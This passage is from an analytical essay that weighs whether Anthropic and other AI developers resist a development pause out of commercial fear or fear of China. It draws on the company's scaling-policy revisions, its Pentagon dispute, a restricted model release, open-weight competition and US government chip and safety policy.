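Anthropic's research is better evidence of what it was willing to do alone. METR found that the company had roughly doubled its pace in a year, based on about 11 weeks of internal data from mid-August to late October. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Amodei published his call to slow down during that period. METR compared Anthropic's pace with the previous year's, so the finding can't show whether the company slowed down after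 the essay. Either fear would explain a decision to continue, because nobody else had agreed to slow down.

### The promise to pause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay a model's release whenever its safety measures could not keep up with the model's abilities. In February 2026, the company removed the commitment to pause or delay regardless of what competitors did.

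Kaplan told Time magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Anthropic also said that tests for dangerous abilities often gave unclear results, that the US government had shown little interest in regulation, and that a single company could not meet the strictest security requirements without help.

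Kaplan's reason applies to any competitor, American or Chinese, so it is more consistent with fear of losing sales than with fear of China. But it is equally consistent with wanting to keep a careful company among the leaders, and someone with no financial interest in Anthropic could make the same argument. The revision therefore shows that the company would not promise to pause alone, but it doesn't show why.

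Under the new policy, Anthropic said it would delay development if its leaders judged both that the company was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The November delay fits that rule. Karpf had already pointed out in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leading developer can lose some time without losing its lead, but it can also gain from a general slowdown that keeps the current rankings in place.

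*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* lists five places where the authority to delay a training run might lie, including Anthropic's scaling policy, its customers, the companies that finance its computing and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and argues that none is now set up to use it. Anthropic's managers have since shown that they can delay a run when they want to, and they can end the delay in January whether or not outsiders agree. 李 reports that Anthropic is considering another revision of the scaling policy, to guarantee that humans remain in control of developing frontier models. That would restrict how the company trains models without obliging it to stop.

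### When Anthropic gave up revenue

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He gave no sums, but some are known from other sources.

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies majority-owned by organizations in China and other countries where it does not offer its models, even if the companies operate elsewhere. Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. Rijo gives Anthropic's revenue for that quarter as $1.4 billion, so a loss of $300 million a year would have been about 5% of its annualized sales at the time.

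Anthropic's ban is what we would expect from a company that fears China's progress. But it also makes it harder for Chinese developers, whose models push down Anthropic's prices, to train on Claude's answers. The ban may have reduced Anthropic's sales in 2025 while protecting some of its later profit.

The dispute with the Pentagon put more money at risk. Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, but refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's finance chief told a court in March that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

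Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms shows that its managers will sometimes put another principle ahead of their fears about sales and China, though it did not require them to slow any research. Fear of losing sales would probably have led them to agree, and fear of China would have made it hard to withhold any lawful use from their own country's armed forces.

The refusal also had a commercial benefit. Within days, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Nolan reports that Anthropic nevertheless warned investors of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute, and that some customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The refusal may have attracted consumers while worrying businesses. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, much as Liu would expect when one company turns down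 business alone.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was closer to a pause. The company judged the model too good at finding software flaws for general sale, and gave around 50 organizations access so that they could repair their own systems first. It also promised up to $100 million in free use. Once the credits ran out, participants were to pay $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic could still earn money from the model. How much revenue it missed by restricting the release is unknown.

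Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes critics' long-standing accusation of "doom marketing", which is that Anthropic advertises its products by calling them dangerous. Withholding a model as too powerful to sell fits this accusation, because it is an effective way to advertise the next one. The restriction could also have suited a company that was short of chips. None of this shows that the danger was invented, and Anthropic could have wanted both safety and publicity.

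These sums are small compared with the loss from a long pause, except for the possible cost of the Pentagon dispute. In the earlier example, pausing alone for a year cost Anthropic $57 billion, about half the revenue it would otherwise have earned. A company that accepts a loss of 5% might still refuse one of 50%.

Anthropic is willing to give away more than that in equity. It has said it will put an initial 5% of its equity into a fund for the public, according to Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*. At the offer price, that stake would be worth between $55 billion and $72 billion. The gift dilutes existing shareholders but leaves the company's models, customers and lead untouched, whereas a pause would put all three at risk. Its managers could therefore be generous with money and still fear falling behind.

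Mowshowitz, who follows Anthropic closely, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. Its lobbying has also been inconsistent. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he doubted that a leaked bill Anthropic drafted was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A month later, Amodei argued that states should be free in most areas to go further than federal law, and that new rules should not weaken companies' liability for harm. That position would expose Anthropic to more lawsuits and regulators, which is hard to explain as a search for protection, though it may have been a response to the criticism.

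### Companies with other income

Alphabet took in just over $400 billion in 2025 and Meta about $200 billion, mostly from advertising. A loss of $57 billion would be about 14% of Alphabet's revenue. If fear of losing AI model sales were the main obstacle to pausing, these two companies should find it easiest to pause.

Alphabet is especially well protected. It owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing capacity, and Patience reports that Google's new agent for office work can use Claude instead of Gemini. If Google stopped improving Gemini and customers moved to Claude, Alphabet would keep some of the income. Meta has even less direct revenue to lose. According to Patience, it makes no money directly from either of its new models and has no cloud business or corporate sales force to sell them.

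Yet the developers known to have delayed training in 2026 are OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on AI for nearly all their income. A leader of Google DeepMind endorsed slower development on 12 September, but so did the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta was not among the four companies whose leaders spoke up that day, and it released its first frontier model a month later.

This result goes against the simplest commercial prediction, but other income does not make a company indifferent to AI. Google earns most of its money from search advertising, which it could lose if people took their questions to a rival's chatbot. Meta had only just caught up with the leaders, so by pausing it might have lost a business it was hoping to build. A comparison of present revenue would not include these future losses.

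Fear of China can't explain the difference either, because all four companies are based in the same country, which a Chinese lead would threaten. OpenAI's security failures and the beliefs of Anthropic's founders are more likely explanations. The comparison can't separate the motives, because it covers only four companies and they differ in many ways besides their income. An offer to cover one developer's losses during a pause would be a better test, but nobody has made such an offer.

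### American open-weight models

In October, Meta gave away Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that it called the most capable American open-weight model at the time. The model should help separate commercial motives from concern about China, because it could take sales from Anthropic and OpenAI without extending China's lead.

However, the Chinese open-weight models are stronger than the American ones. Even Amazon's Ergo, now the best American one, was much further behind the closed leaders at its launch than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was at its own. So even a developer that cared only about sales would worry more about the Chinese models.

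Anthropic's policy proposals are more useful evidence of its motives. Most of them are aimed at China, but its proposed safety tests would also cover models from Meta or Amazon. Fear of China alone would not lead Anthropic to propose that, but fear of cheap competition would, and so would concern about misuse, the reason Amodei gives. The tests are evidence that he is worried about more than China, but not that he is worried about sales.

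OpenAI and Google signed the July letter defending open weights, which seems odd for companies that fear being undercut. OpenAI has also published open-weight models. But the companies gave up nothing by signing, and staying silent might have looked hostile.

Prices would be better evidence than letters. If a closed developer cut its prices soon after a strong American release, that would show it took the commercial threat seriously wherever the model came from. OpenAI's September price cuts can't show this, because they came after Moonshot's Kimi K3 but before Muse Spark Open. Ergo had been out for only four days by 5 December, which is too short a time to judge any response.

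### Why governments resist

When a developer pauses, a government may lose economic growth, tax revenue and the rising share prices that voters' savings depend on. It can therefore have an economic reason to resist a pause as well as a military one. A government that cared only about security would do almost anything to avoid helping China's AI industry but would accept a slowdown that China verifiably shared, whereas one that feared for growth would dislike even a shared slowdown.

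American officials have given both reasons. Trump cited China when he rejected a slowdown in September 2026. Sacks made an argument that doesn't depend on competition with China in November 2025, while still the White House's AI adviser. He wrote that AI investment accounted for half of the country's economic growth and that a reversal would risk a recession.

The government's decisions on chips are just as mixed. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 was more powerful than any chip Nvidia could previously sell in China. A government that feared China's progress above all would be unlikely to sell it better chips for a share of the revenue, although supporters of such sales also make a security argument, that they keep China dependent on American technology. The licensing rule of November 2026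 went in the other direction by restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres.

The Pentagon dispute fits neither motive well. The government excluded Anthropic from federal work, which hurt a leading American developer and denied federal agencies some of the best models available. It evidently cared more about deciding how the military could use AI than about Anthropic's revenue. A federal court ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

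Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has mostly encouraged companies to police themselves on safety. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated outside evaluators across the industry. Neither approach would require anyone to stop training, so a government could support both whether it was worried about growth or about its lead over China. If China offered to slow down together, with inspections on both sides, American officials would have to choose between those two concerns.
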